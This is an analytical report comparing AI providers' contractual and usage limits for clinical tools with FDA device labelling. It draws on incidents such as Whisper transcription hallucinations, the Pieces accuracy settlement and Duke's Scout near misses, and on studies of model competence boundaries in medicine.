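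The addendum caps OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times what the customer pays in a year, whichever is greater. The cap is therefore $1 million for a hospital that pays $200,000 a year and $6 million for one that pays $2 million. The customer has no matching cap. The addendum also excludes indirect damages on both sides, except for breaches of the sections that contain the healthcare restrictions. Most of the duties in those sections fall on the customer. OpenAI's 2026 documents refer to a "Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum", so a hospital that signs today may get different wording.

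OpenAI sets more specific limits in its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on November 13. Users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should always verify its information and exercise independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". They may not use it to analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as electrocardiogram (ECG) waveforms and genomic sequences.

These limits closely follow the US criteria for decision support software that does not count as a medical device. The image criterion covers the same kinds of data, and the review criterion also depends on whether clinicians rely primarily on the software. ConductAtlas' *ChatGPT for Healthcare Use Restrictions*, a page from a service that monitors companies' terms, suggests that the ban on images and signals may be meant to keep the product outside device regulation. The similar wording makes this plausible.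 If so, the ban is poor evidence of how well the model reads ECGs, because it would make legal sense even for a model that read them perfectly.

In a later clause that covers all its services, OpenAI rules out "diagnosis or treatment of any health condition" as an intended use. This is hard to reconcile with the clause on ChatGPT for Healthcare, where OpenAI assumes that clinicians will use the output when making decisions about patients, and with an addendum that sets conditions for using the service in the practice of medicine.

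OpenAI's contract doesn't make clear whether the service terms or the addendum takes precedence. The service terms override the customer's agreement if the two conflict, but the addendum also overrides the agreement on the addendum's own subject. If OpenAI and a hospital disagreed about whether differential diagnosis was an intended use, they might first have to resolve which document governs.

### What the product pages promote

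On its January launch page, OpenAI wrote that cited answers help clinicians reason through cases, so that patients "get to the right diagnosis and treatment sooner". On a current product page, it offers to "help clinicians make better decisions, faster".

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026), a training page for customers, gives more specific example prompts. One is a question about which tests to order for a 62-year-old man in the emergency department with fever, shortness of breath and new confusion, and how the results would guide treatment. Another is a request for a plan for a 74-year-old woman with heart failure and worsening kidney function. A paediatrician's prompt is for a note, including an assessment and plan, on a wheezing three-year-old. The page also includes the neurologist's question about memory decline after a stroke, with a template that other doctors can fill in.

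The templates' options include emergency department and intensive care settings, and suspected stroke and sepsis. FDA's exclusion for decision support does not cover time-critical decisions in such cases. OpenAI's service terms follow the exclusion's criteria on images and reliance but do not ban urgent use.

One of the prompts shows why a clinician might want more guidance. It describes a "routine" assessment of a 28-year-old woman with knee discomfort, calf tightness and chest wall soreness after long travel and more exercise than usual. It asks for a list of possible diagnoses, then for ways to tell a knee problem from muscle strain, inflamed rib cartilage and stress. A blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lung can cause the same symptoms. The prompt doesn't mention this possibility, though a good model might add it. The page doesn't tell the clinician to check for serious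 diagnoses missing from the prompt or the reply, and it doesn't repeat the service terms' instruction to verify the output.

OpenAI's addendum, service terms and help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians all leave responsibility for decisions with the professional. In its prompts, however, OpenAI invites clinicians to use the product in diagnosis, a purpose that the service terms rule out.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

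Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use similar disclaimers to shift liability towards users. The providers don't all put the limit in the same place.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treated healthcare as a high-risk use in its September 2025 usage policy. A qualified professional had to review medical advice before it reached the person concerned, and the customer had to disclose that AI was involved. These requirements applied to consumer products, not to tools that one business supplies to another. They would therefore not have covered a neurologist using Claude through a hospital's software, and OpenAI's 2026 rule on licensed advice does not cover that neurologist either.

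In its 2025 terms, Google told developers who use its Gemini models not to rely on the service for medical advice. Its model card for MedGemma, a family of medical models that developers can download and adapt, is much more detailed. The card identifies the intended users as developers in healthcare and the life sciences, lists the kinds of medical image in the training data, and gives results on medical benchmarks. It also states that the output is not meant to directly inform diagnosis, patient management or treatment, and that developers must validate and adapt the model for their own use.

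In 2025, Microsoft described the healthcare models in its Azure cloud catalogue as intended for research and model development, and not for clinical deployment as they stood. It said that nobody had established how well they performed in diagnosis or treatment, and it left any regulatory clearance to the customer. The statement about performance is more useful to a clinician than an ordinary disclaimer because it makes clear that the evidence is missing.

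The MedGemma card is the closest of these documents to a device label, although it has no indication for use. That omission is reasonable for a component that someone else must turn into a product, because that developer can choose a condition and a group of patients, test the adapted model and write the instructions. OpenAI's similar disclaimer is harder to justify for ChatGPT for Healthcare, which clinicians receive as a finished product.

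### A device label beside a provider's documents

The UpDoc insulin app is a useful comparison because the FDA published the limits under which it cleared the app. The right-hand column below combines statements from the contract, service terms and promotional pages for ChatGPT for Healthcare.

| | UpDoc's clearance and labelling | OpenAI's documents for ChatGPT for Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Diagnosed type 2 diabetes | None stated as a limit; prompts cover sepsis, heart failure, dementia and others |
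| Patients | Aged 18 or over | None stated as a limit; prompts include a child of three and a man of 79 |
| User | The patient, under a trained clinician's plan | Staff admitted by the hospital, with the licences their work requires |
| Setting | Between appointments, by prescription | No setting excluded; prompts include emergency and intensive care |
| Inputs | Glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses of 14 supported insulins | Almost anything except medical images, signals and genomic sequences |
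| Contraindications | Not for type 1 diabetes | None by disease or patient |
| Tested performance | Software tests and human-factors studies | Benchmark scores and physician ratings; the customer must test its own uses |
| Change notice | Through the app, the portal and updated labelling | A changelog for the usage policy; no promise about model changes in the service terms or addendum |
| Legal effect | Duties fall mainly on the manufacturer | Duties fall mainly on the customer |

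The first two rows differ because OpenAI limits who may use the product and lets those users decide which patients to use it for. This respects clinicians' judgment, but it leaves out information they would need to make that decision, such as whether OpenAI tested the model on children's cases.

The documents are most alike in their intended user, because both OpenAI and UpDoc depend on a trained professional. OpenAI's instruction to verify every answer applies in both outpatient clinics and intensive care, though a doctor in intensive care may have only minutes to do it.

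OpenAI's terms limit the type of data users may enter but don't address whether the data are complete. The neurologist can learn from them not to upload a brain scan, but not which facts about the patient to include. If the question omits the patient's sleeping tablets, which can impair memory, the model may rank dementia too high. The terms don't warn of this. FDA's draft guidance would have device makers describe the necessary inputs and the effect of leaving one out.

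A rule against relying solely on a model's output isn't a contraindication, because it applies to every patient in the same way and so can't help a clinician recognise a patient for whom the model is a bad choice.

UpDoc's evidence is modest, as the company did no clinical testing for its submission. But its tests concerned a defined product and its intended users, whereas OpenAI's benchmark scores average over many clinical tasks. OpenAI's launch page also cites a study with Penda Health, in which a clinical assistant running on an OpenAI model reduced diagnostic and treatment errors. This is better evidence than a benchmark, but it came from a different product in routine primary care, so it could give a hospital neurologist only limited reassurance.

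Providers can change their documents or their models. ConductAtlas recorded 24 changes to OpenAI's terms and policies over 30 days in mid-2026, though its copy of the ChatGPT for Healthcare clause had much the same wording that summer as in November. A change to the model could matter more to patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has asked how device manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate advance notice of changes and the right to stay on a fixed version. A small practice using a free clinician edition probably lacks the bargaining power to get either.

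The last row explains many of the others. A device maker must support the claim on its label with evidence, though a clinician may still use the device in ways the label doesn't cover. A model provider's terms require the customer to stay within certain limits, but the provider doesn't have to show that the model works well within them.

Enforcement also depends heavily on the customer. For API and general enterprise customers, OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) makes the customer responsible for monitoring its own users. API customers who send patient data must use a setting that stops OpenAI from logging the content for human review. OpenAI may still screen that content automatically, and can suspend access or end the agreement if it finds persistent violations. The setting protects patient privacy, but it makes it harder for OpenAI to learn that a hospital's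 use has gone beyond the terms.

### The providers' defence

Providers have a good reason not to write indications. A dermatology clinic, an insurer and a law firm can all use the same model, and no list of conditions and patients would fit all three. A complete list would be too long to help anyone, and the provider could never test everything on it. The company that builds a product on the model is better placed to state the limits because it knows who will use the product, with which patients and for what decision.

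FDA accepts much of this. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the agency's August discussion paper would focus testing on the finished device as it would be deployed, rather than on the general-purpose model alone. The discussion paper also treats unclear boundaries of intended use as a risk in themselves.

The defence works well for a provider that sells API access and makes no medical claims, but poorly for OpenAI with ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI built that product, chose the medical sources, wrote the prompts and decided which customers to approach, so it knows how the product is used about as well as any builder could.

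A provider that can't list every use of its model can still report the uses it has tested. OpenAI had physicians rate responses across 27 uses of its link to patient records. It could publish a table of those uses with the number of cases, the results for each age group and the failures, and list the common requests it had not tested. A neurologist could then check whether anyone had tested the model on cognitive decline after a stroke, although the table would not be a set of indications.

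Respondents to FDA's paper disagreed about how to divide responsibility, among other issues. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Groups that represent healthcare organisations want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. The groups have an interest in this position because their members would otherwise bear more of the liability, but it is reasonable where the maker holds the test data.

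The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model providers, device makers and health systems, wants limits on what FDA asks for. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it also opposes broad claims about a system's general competence. It prefers tests of specific tasks under "defined intended-use conditions", which would identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't. The Chamber is writing about products that are legally devices, but providers could apply the same method to their clinical editions without waiting for a ruling on device status.

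### A confidential file for the regulator

The division of labour between provider and builder works only if the builder can find out enough about the model, such as what would make it refuse to answer and when the provider plans to update it. European law already requires providers to give builders some information about their models. In the United States, the FDA has only suggested a voluntary confidential file, called the Foundation Model Device Master File.

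Under the proposal, a model's developer would file information with FDA through a programme the agency already runs for devices. A device maker would ask the developer for permission to cite the file in its own application. The developer wouldn't have to publish the information or show it to the device maker.

Hall Render gives the possible contents:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
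- supported uses, known limitations and failure modes
- results on healthcare benchmarks, including results for subgroups
- safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

Covington adds that developers could supply the information as model cards. A file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective with its particular settings, users and patients.

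One file could serve many device makers and save the FDA from reviewing the same facts repeatedly. For the regulator, it would also fill several gaps in the comparison with UpDoc, especially on tested performance and notice of changes.

Developers may not want to take part. Innolitics quotes a question in which FDA acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Medical devices are probably a small part of the market for a company that sells to every industry. A written list of failure modes could be used against the company in a lawsuit, and promising notice of updates could delay them. A provider might also be reluctant to help FDA review medical devices built on its model while its contracts state that the service isn't meant to be used as a medical device.

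Developers' recent record on public disclosure is not encouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, which may partly explain the fall. It also found that developers were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. FDA would like the file to include the origin of the training data. Developers might tell a regulator in confidence what they won't publish, so the index can't be used to predict how many would file.

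Developers' commercial incentive to disclose could grow. Innolitics suggests that good disclosure could help a developer stand out to device makers that need FDA clearance. A company choosing between two similar models would have reason to prefer the one with a file. But the incentive would depend on enough generative devices being made for those customers to be worth winning, and FDA counts none so far.

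Confidentiality also limits how useful the file could be to clinicians. If a developer told FDA that its model often confuses two causes of memory loss, the neurologist would not see that statement, and the device maker might not either. FDA would have to find a way to get a warning into the device's labelling without revealing the file's contents.

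## Use outside the stated limits: evidence and incidents

Clinicians sometimes use a product outside its stated limits, even when the warnings are clear. They may decide that a patient would benefit from using an authorised medical device in a way its labelling doesn't cover. This is called off-label use, and US law largely leaves the decision to them.

### Off-label use of a device

Section 396 of title 21 of the United States Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), protects a practitioner's freedom to choose "any legally marketed device" for a patient with any illness, provided they have a legitimate professional relationship. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* traces the rule to the US Constitution, which leaves the regulation of medical practice to the states. A doctor who uses a device off-label may therefore have to answer to a state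 medical board.

For example, FDA cleared the UpDoc insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, but a doctor might want to prescribe it to a 17-year-old with the same disease. The app calculates doses by fixed rules from the doctor's own settings, and FDA has reviewed it for patients only a year older, so the doctor would mainly have to consider whether a 17-year-old differs from those patients in a way that matters. Prescribing it for type 1 diabetes would be a bigger step, because the labelling advises against it.

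Companies don't have the same freedom. The full section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *21 USC 396*, preserves FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling. It also keeps the ban on promoting unapproved uses, so UpDoc could not advertise its app for teenagers.

### Why the term fits a general-purpose model badly

A general-purpose model that isn't a medical device has no device label, so a neurologist who asks it to rank diagnoses isn't using it off-label. The provider's usage policy is a poor substitute for a label, because its limits may be legal precautions. Products that other companies build on these models often have no device labelling either. Freyer and colleagues listed 16 health applications, none of them approved as a device. Five were for health professionals, and three of those offered decision support.

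Section 396 doesn't help the neurologist much. If the chatbot is not a device, the section doesn't apply, and the neurologist can consult the chatbot as freely as a textbook, subject to privacy and state law. If it is a device that FDA should have reviewed but hasn't, it may not be "legally marketed", so the section may not protect its use.

The neurologist also has no authorised use from which to extend evidence to the new case. A provider's own tests could partly fill this gap, but only if the provider published separate results for each task.

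Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, but this duty doesn't cover software that isn't a device. A neurologist who gets a dangerous answer can tell the model's provider or the hospital, but neither necessarily has to pass the report to a regulator.

### Whisper in medical transcription

Whisper is OpenAI's model for turning recorded speech into text. In *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". OpenAI also recommended against using it in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could seriously affect the outcome.

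By October 2024, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had nevertheless started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla. The company estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits. Another vendor, Hint Health, had added Whisper to its app so that doctors could record and transcribe consultations, according to Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*.

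The warning plausibly covers clinical notes because the next doctor may prescribe from them, though a vendor could argue that writing a note is not a decision. OpenAI also had little means of enforcing its advice, because Whisper is open source and OpenAI can't suspend a company that runs its own copy as it could suspend an API customer. Clinicians who used Nabla's tool had no particular reason to read OpenAI's disclosures about Whisper, a component of the tool.

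*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invented text. The researchers used 13,140 recordings, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed every recording twice, in April and May 2023, because Whisper's inventions tended to change from one run to the next. They then checked by hand the recordings where the two versions differed and contained more words than the speaker had said.

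The researchers confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence. In 13%, Whisper had made up names, relationships or health conditions, the inventions most likely to damage a medical record. One speaker mentioned a rescuer on the way, and Whisper added a worker who had "sustained critical shock". Burke and Schellmann describe another example, in which it invented a medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

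The rate of invented text was 1.7% for recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Silence seems to be part of the reason, since invented text was more common in recordings with a larger share of non-speech. That share averaged 41% for speakers with aphasia and 15% for the rest. The neurologist's stroke patients could therefore be at higher risk of a false transcript than most patients.

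A 15-minute consultation contains about 90 ten-second stretches. If each stretch had an independent 1.4% chance of producing invented text, about 72% of such consultations would have some in their transcripts. This is only an illustration, because the recordings behind the 1.4% rate were interviews and Nabla had trained its version further on medical language. But it helps explain why people who worked with long recordings gave the Associated Press much higher figures. A researcher who studied public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected.

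The 1.4% figure was also out of date when the press reported it. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 recordings and found invented text in only 12. They also reran 250 recordings chosen at random from the original set, and one had invented text that had not appeared in the earlier runs. OpenAI had clearly improved the model, but a vendor running its own copy would benefit only after installing the update.

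The researchers also tested products from five other companies on the same 187 recordings, and none of them invented text. This comparison favours the competitors because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed. The other products might have failed on different recordings.

Nabla told the Associated Press that it knew Whisper could invent text and was working on the problem. It required clinicians to edit and approve each note, but said this could change. It also erased the original audio, for what it called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Erasing recordings protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the clinician's memory as the main check on the transcript. Nabla could have reduced this problem by keeping the audio until the clinician approved the note.

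Burke and Schellmann did not identify any patient harmed by a false transcript. They noted that the effects are hard to know because consultations are confidential. OpenAI told them that it was studying how to reduce invented text and used researchers' feedback in its updates. The 2023 error rates are a poor guide to any current product.

### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies advertised the accuracy of its product, whereas OpenAI had warned people about Whisper's. The Dallas company sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and drafted clinical notes. The tool had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per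 100,000, which is the same threshold.

In September 2024, the Office of the Texas Attorney General alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending the company patient data in real time. The state acted under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). Because this is a consumer-protection law, the state did not first have to show that the product was a medical device.

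A severe-error rate as low as 1 per 100,000 is very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the 1 per 100,000 claim, they would need to compare about 300,000 summaries with the patients' records and find no severe errors. The claim also depends on what counts as severe, and on whether the 100,000 refers to summaries, sentences or individual facts.

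The settlement did not impose a financial penalty or establish the true error rate. Instead, Pieces agreed to define any accuracy figure in its advertising and describe how it calculated the figure, or to have an independent auditor support the claim. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, list what the company must also tell customers:

- the types of data and models it used in training
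- the product's intended purpose, and any training that users need
- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks, including injury from inaccurate output
- misuses that could make errors or harm more likely
- anything else users reasonably need to understand an output and "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy".

This list is similar to a device's instructions for use, but it binds only one company. Singer and colleagues, who are lawyers, think it indicates what state enforcers may expect of any company that sells generative AI.

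The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that Pieces "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and maintains that it reported its error rate accurately. The company accused the attorney general's office of misrepresenting the agreement, saying it concerned only how Pieces reported the rate and did not mention the safety of its products. However, the agreement does require Pieces to disclose risks to patients. Pieces also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for the severity of errors in hospital summaries. This is a fair point, but the lack of a common scale is also a good reason to make a company define its figures.

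The agreement lasts five years, though the state can rescind it on request after one year. Smarter Technologies has since acquired Pieces, according to a headline in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI.

The state's case concerned marketing, not hospitals using the product for the wrong purpose. But an inflated accuracy figure can lead staff to rely on a product beyond its competence limits. A doctor who believes that a summary has a one in 100,000 chance of a severe error has little reason to check it against the record.

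### What clinicians asked Scout to do

Yeh and colleagues studied everyday use of Scout, Duke's record-search tool, by analysing 80,465 tasks that 2,635 users gave it between September 2025 and August 2026. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labelled each distinct prompt by purpose, requested operation and form of answer. A physician had developed the categories using 500 sample prompts, and later reviewed another sample.

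Yeh and colleagues call the purpose of a prompt its "intended use". They inferred this purpose from what the user typed, so the term does not have the same meaning as in device law. The labelling model had no access to the patient's record or Scout's reply, and the team did not estimate how often the labels were right.

Direct clinical care accounted for 92.5% of tasks. Research made up 2.1%, administration 1.1%, quality and safety work 1.0%, and education 0.1%, while the purpose of the remaining 3.1% was unclear. The operations were more varied:

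| Operation | Share of tasks | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 40.4% | The patient's medical history as it relates to sleep medicine |
| Retrieve a fact | 15.9% | Why the patient was referred to gastroenterology |
| Draft or rewrite | 15.7% | A short handover for another cardiologist |
| Evaluate or derive | 14.7% | The correct triage level, from vital signs, history and medications |
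| Extract set fields | 10.9% | Highest and lowest temperature, lowest blood pressure and use of a ventilator |
| Unclear | 2.5% | |

Duke states that Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. The "evaluate or derive" category includes calculations and eligibility checks, which may be well within that limit, but also risk assessments and recommendations. The triage request comes close to the limit. Another user asked for an overnight intensive care "assessment and plan", which would normally include treatment.

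The study doesn't show how often Scout crossed the limit. Scout might have declined such requests, or copied a plan that a doctor had already written in the record. To find out, Duke would have to compare Scout's replies with the stated limit. The team also tried to label whether each request gave enough context, but dropped the labels when a physician found them unreliable. A filter that flags out-of-scope requests from the prompt alone might be similarly unreliable.

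Duke has stricter rules for prompts that users save to a shared library, which it calls SmartTasks. The evidence it requires depends on how many people will use the prompt:

| Users | Evidence before use |
|---|---|
| One | None beyond Scout's general approval; the user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least 5 patient cases |
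| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, which reviewers also assess for safety, and educational material |
| All eligible users | Approval by the health system, with continuing automated checks |

Five cases is a weak test. A prompt has to succeed in all five, since four out of five is only 80%, but a prompt that fails a third of the time would still pass about 13% of the time. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Only two of the 752 saved prompts had been approved for the whole health system.

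The rules also don't cover prompts that users type from scratch or paste from their own notes, and these made up 81% of tasks. Yeh and colleagues defend this openness because they found that restrictions had pushed users to develop prompts in personal documents, where the hospital couldn't see them. They prefer to let clinicians write what they like, while logging every task and requiring more evidence as a prompt comes into wider use. This seems a reasonable way to find errors afterwards, but it offers less protection to the first patient affected.

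### Two near misses at Duke

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke were evaluating a Scout task that wrote discharge summaries. They found that the model sometimes misread doses written out in sentences and added them up incorrectly. If a note said that a patient took one tablet in the morning and another only if the pain returned, for instance, a total of two tablets a day would look plausible but be wrong. Only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the errors.

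The clinicians caught the problem before the task went into clinical use, and no affected output entered a patient's record. Duke told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in the discharge task and then, by June, in the instructions for all of Scout. Hundreds of people already had access to Scout by then. Yeh and colleagues describe no warning to those users.

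Summarising a patient's medicines was within Scout's stated purpose, so a clinician who followed Duke's rules could still have received a wrong dose figure from Scout. The written limit excluded diagnosis and treatment advice but not arithmetic. Duke found the weakness in arithmetic through testing and then added a limit to cover it.

The other near miss, in May, involved Scout's main safeguard, the citation behind each claim. Scout uses a separate AI process to search the record, and the software checks that the search has returned evidence. Duke found during testing that the search could fail after this check, which in principle allowed Scout to write an answer without evidence. A user who had learned to trust the citations would have had little warning. Duke moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two automated tests that run before every release.

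The May problem also led Duke to build a form for reporting errors inside Scout. Until then, reports could arrive by email or in a chat channel, which became too slow as more people used the tool. Yeh and colleagues could not compile a complete series of incidents, so these two cases can't provide an error rate.

### Medical chatbots in OpenAI's store

Duke could correct Scout because it controlled the software and kept logs. OpenAI runs a public store where anyone can offer a customised version of ChatGPT with its own name, description and instructions. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) found 6,233 medical chatbots there in January 2026. The study examined the 1,000 with the most conversations, and 250 each from the middle and bottom of the ranking.

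To measure compliance with OpenAI's policies, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions for signs of unsafe health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activity. A clustering program divided the scores into a lower and a higher group, and the researchers counted the higher group as non-compliant. This group made up 49.8% of the sample. It included 54.3% of the most popular chatbots but only 33.6% of the least popular, so the figure for the whole store may be lower.

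Human reviewers agreed with the automated judgments in about nine out of ten cases, so the scores probably reflect how the chatbots present themselves, but they are weaker evidence that the chatbots broke OpenAI's rules. The researchers found those rules vague, especially on whether a disclaimer makes medical advice acceptable, and wrote their own criteria. They cite OpenAI's privacy policy as the source for its usage policies, so it is unclear which rules they applied. They also judged compliance from the store listings, and a chatbot called "Instant Diagnosis AI" might behave more cautiously than its name suggests.

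In a separate test, the researchers asked each chatbot a diagnostic question from a medical exam benchmark five times and used Gemini to grade the answers from 0 to 1 for accuracy and related qualities. About a quarter of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower. Scores had almost no correlation with how many conversations or reviews a chatbot had, so popularity would not help a clinician choose a reliable one.

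Five chatbots scored zero, and the researchers found from the replies that all five had declined to answer, saying they could not give medical advice. The chatbots that kept most strictly to a limit on medical use therefore received the lowest mark, and a dangerously wrong diagnosis would have scored about the same.

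## Competence boundaries and how they are measured

Marking those five refusals as wrong answers conflated scope with competence. A maker or provider sets in writing which cases a chatbot should take, but someone has to measure how well it would handle a case.

### Two different lines

Suppose the label of an electrocardiogram program covers adults only. Its patients then fall into four groups:

| | The program handles such patients well | The program handles such patients badly |
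|---|---|---|
| Inside the stated use | A 60-year-old with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, which the program names correctly | A 35-year-old with a rare inherited rhythm disorder, whose recording the program reports as normal |
| Outside the stated use | A 16-year-old whose heart is much like an adult's, and whose rhythm the program names correctly | A healthy newborn with a pulse of 140, which the program reports as abnormally fast |

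The table covers kinds of patient rather than individual patients because a single right answer may be luck. For 16-year-olds to fall inside the program's competence boundary, the program would have to read many of their rhythms and get enough right to meet the chosen standard.

A clinician who follows the label avoids the false alarm about the newborn but gives up a correct reading for the 16-year-old. The adult with the rare disorder is in more danger, because the label covers this patient and gives the clinician no reason to doubt the result.

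Device manufacturers try to match a device's intended use to the limits of its competence. A manufacturer states the intended population, tests the device on a sample from it and looks for groups with poor results. If it finds such a group, it can improve the device, narrow the indications or add a limitation to the labelling. FDA's draft guidance recommends breaking results down by age, sex and severity, which would help identify these groups. The match is never exact, because a rare disorder may appear only once or twice in the sample, or not at all.

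A general-purpose model has no stated patient population, so even if OpenAI tests ChatGPT on thousands of cases, nobody can say whether those cases are representative. A hospital could define a population itself. For example, a memory clinic could run its last 500 referrals through the model to estimate how well it performs on the clinic's own patients, though not on anyone else's.

### What an average score hides

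Suppose the clinic compares two models on 1,000 patients with memory loss. Of these, 950 have common causes and 50 have autoimmune encephalitis, a treatable inflammation of the brain.

| | Common causes (950) | Encephalitis (50) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 931 right (98%) | 20 right (40%) | 95.1% |
| Model B | 903 right (95%) | 45 right (90%) | 94.8% |

Model A is correct for three more patients per thousand than Model B, but it misses 30 of the 50 patients with encephalitis, while Model B misses five. In a specialist clinic where half the patients had encephalitis, Model A would be right only about 69% of the time.

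Even the breakdown by cause locates the boundary only roughly. Model A's 40% success rate comes from 50 patients, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%. The breakdown also reveals a weakness only if someone thinks to separate the affected group, as was done here for encephalitis. Otherwise, the average hides it. The boundary also depends on the success rate the clinic requires. Model B just meets a 90% requirement for encephalitis but would fail a 95% one.

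### A boundary shared by nine models

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for cancer cases that every leading model gets wrong. They tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 2,005 written decisions. Of these, 1,586 came from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. The other 419 came from published case reports on colorectal cancer, and the answer counted as correct was the treatment the patient's own doctors had given.

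A fixed program containing no language model marked each answer as correct, partial or incorrect. The boundary was drawn around the 845 items (42.1% of the total) that none of the nine models got fully right.

This limit applies to the nine models combined, and each model's own limit is much lower. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 34.2% of all items correctly. At least one of the nine was right on 57.9% of items, but a hospital would need a way to pick the right answer out of nine to benefit from that.

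The share of unsolved items varied widely with the type of decision (a further type had only three items):

| What the model had to do | Items | No model fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Send the patient to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 77.2% |
| Choose the right pathway before starting on it | 110 | 64.5% |
| Ask for a missing fact | 348 | 47.4% |
| Ask for evidence that would decide between pathways | 69 | 34.8% |
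| Choose between permitted options | 920 | 21.7% |
| Recommend treatment in a colorectal case report | 419 | 66.3% |

The models did worst on items that required working out which part of a guideline applied. When breast cancer spreads to the brain, for instance, the doctor has to move from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain metastases. Six of the nine models got fewer than 3% of these items right.

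Models with similar scores could also fail in different ways. GPT-5.5 and Minimax M2.7 had statistically indistinguishable scores on the guideline items, but GPT-5.5 acted too early on 20.6% of them, either going ahead when it should have asked for more information or choosing a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. Minimax M2.7 and the other cautious models acted too early on between 4.2% and 7.7%.

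The 42.1% is probably too high as a measure of what the models couldn't do. The case reports inflate it, because doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and a model that recommends standard treatment won't match them. The 35.7% for guideline items is a better estimate, but the marking was strict there too, because where the guideline called for a next step, the program compared the model's wording with the guideline's and could mark down a good answer phrased differently.

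Two oncologists reviewed a sample of the verdicts and agreed with 93.1% of them. Zhang and colleagues stress that the oncologists endorsed every "incorrect" verdict they saw. This is only limited reassurance, because 481 of the 845 unsolved items had nine partial verdicts and no incorrect ones. The oncologists disagreed with the program about whether partial answers deserved full marks, and one answer wrongly marked down can be enough to put an item beyond the boundary. However, the partial answers to unsolved items averaged only 0.09 out of 1 for content, so most were far from correct.

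Two other oncologists checked the official answers to 80 unsolved items and agreed that two of them were wrong. Errors in the answer key therefore explain little of the result for the guideline items, but the check included only three case-report items.

The paper is also unclear about its largest category, the 920 "permitted options" items. It describes them as choices between treatments, but later counts all of them among the items where the model should ask for more information before acting. No oncologists took the same test, so the study can't show whether a doctor would have scored higher on it.

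Zhang and colleagues conclude that hospitals should build systems that detect when a case is outside a model's competence, rather than keep looking for the best model. They propose running a classifier beside the model to predict whether each case is within its range. A router would send the cases within range to whichever model handles that type of question best. The remaining cases would go to a clinician, with the model's partial reasoning attached.

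They didn't build or test this system. Their marking program finds failures by comparing answers with a key, which a classifier in a clinic wouldn't have. They also argue that larger models won't remove the boundary, but a single test of one generation of models can't establish that. The test does give a hospital reason to check separately whether a model can choose the right guideline.

### Scoring by difficulty

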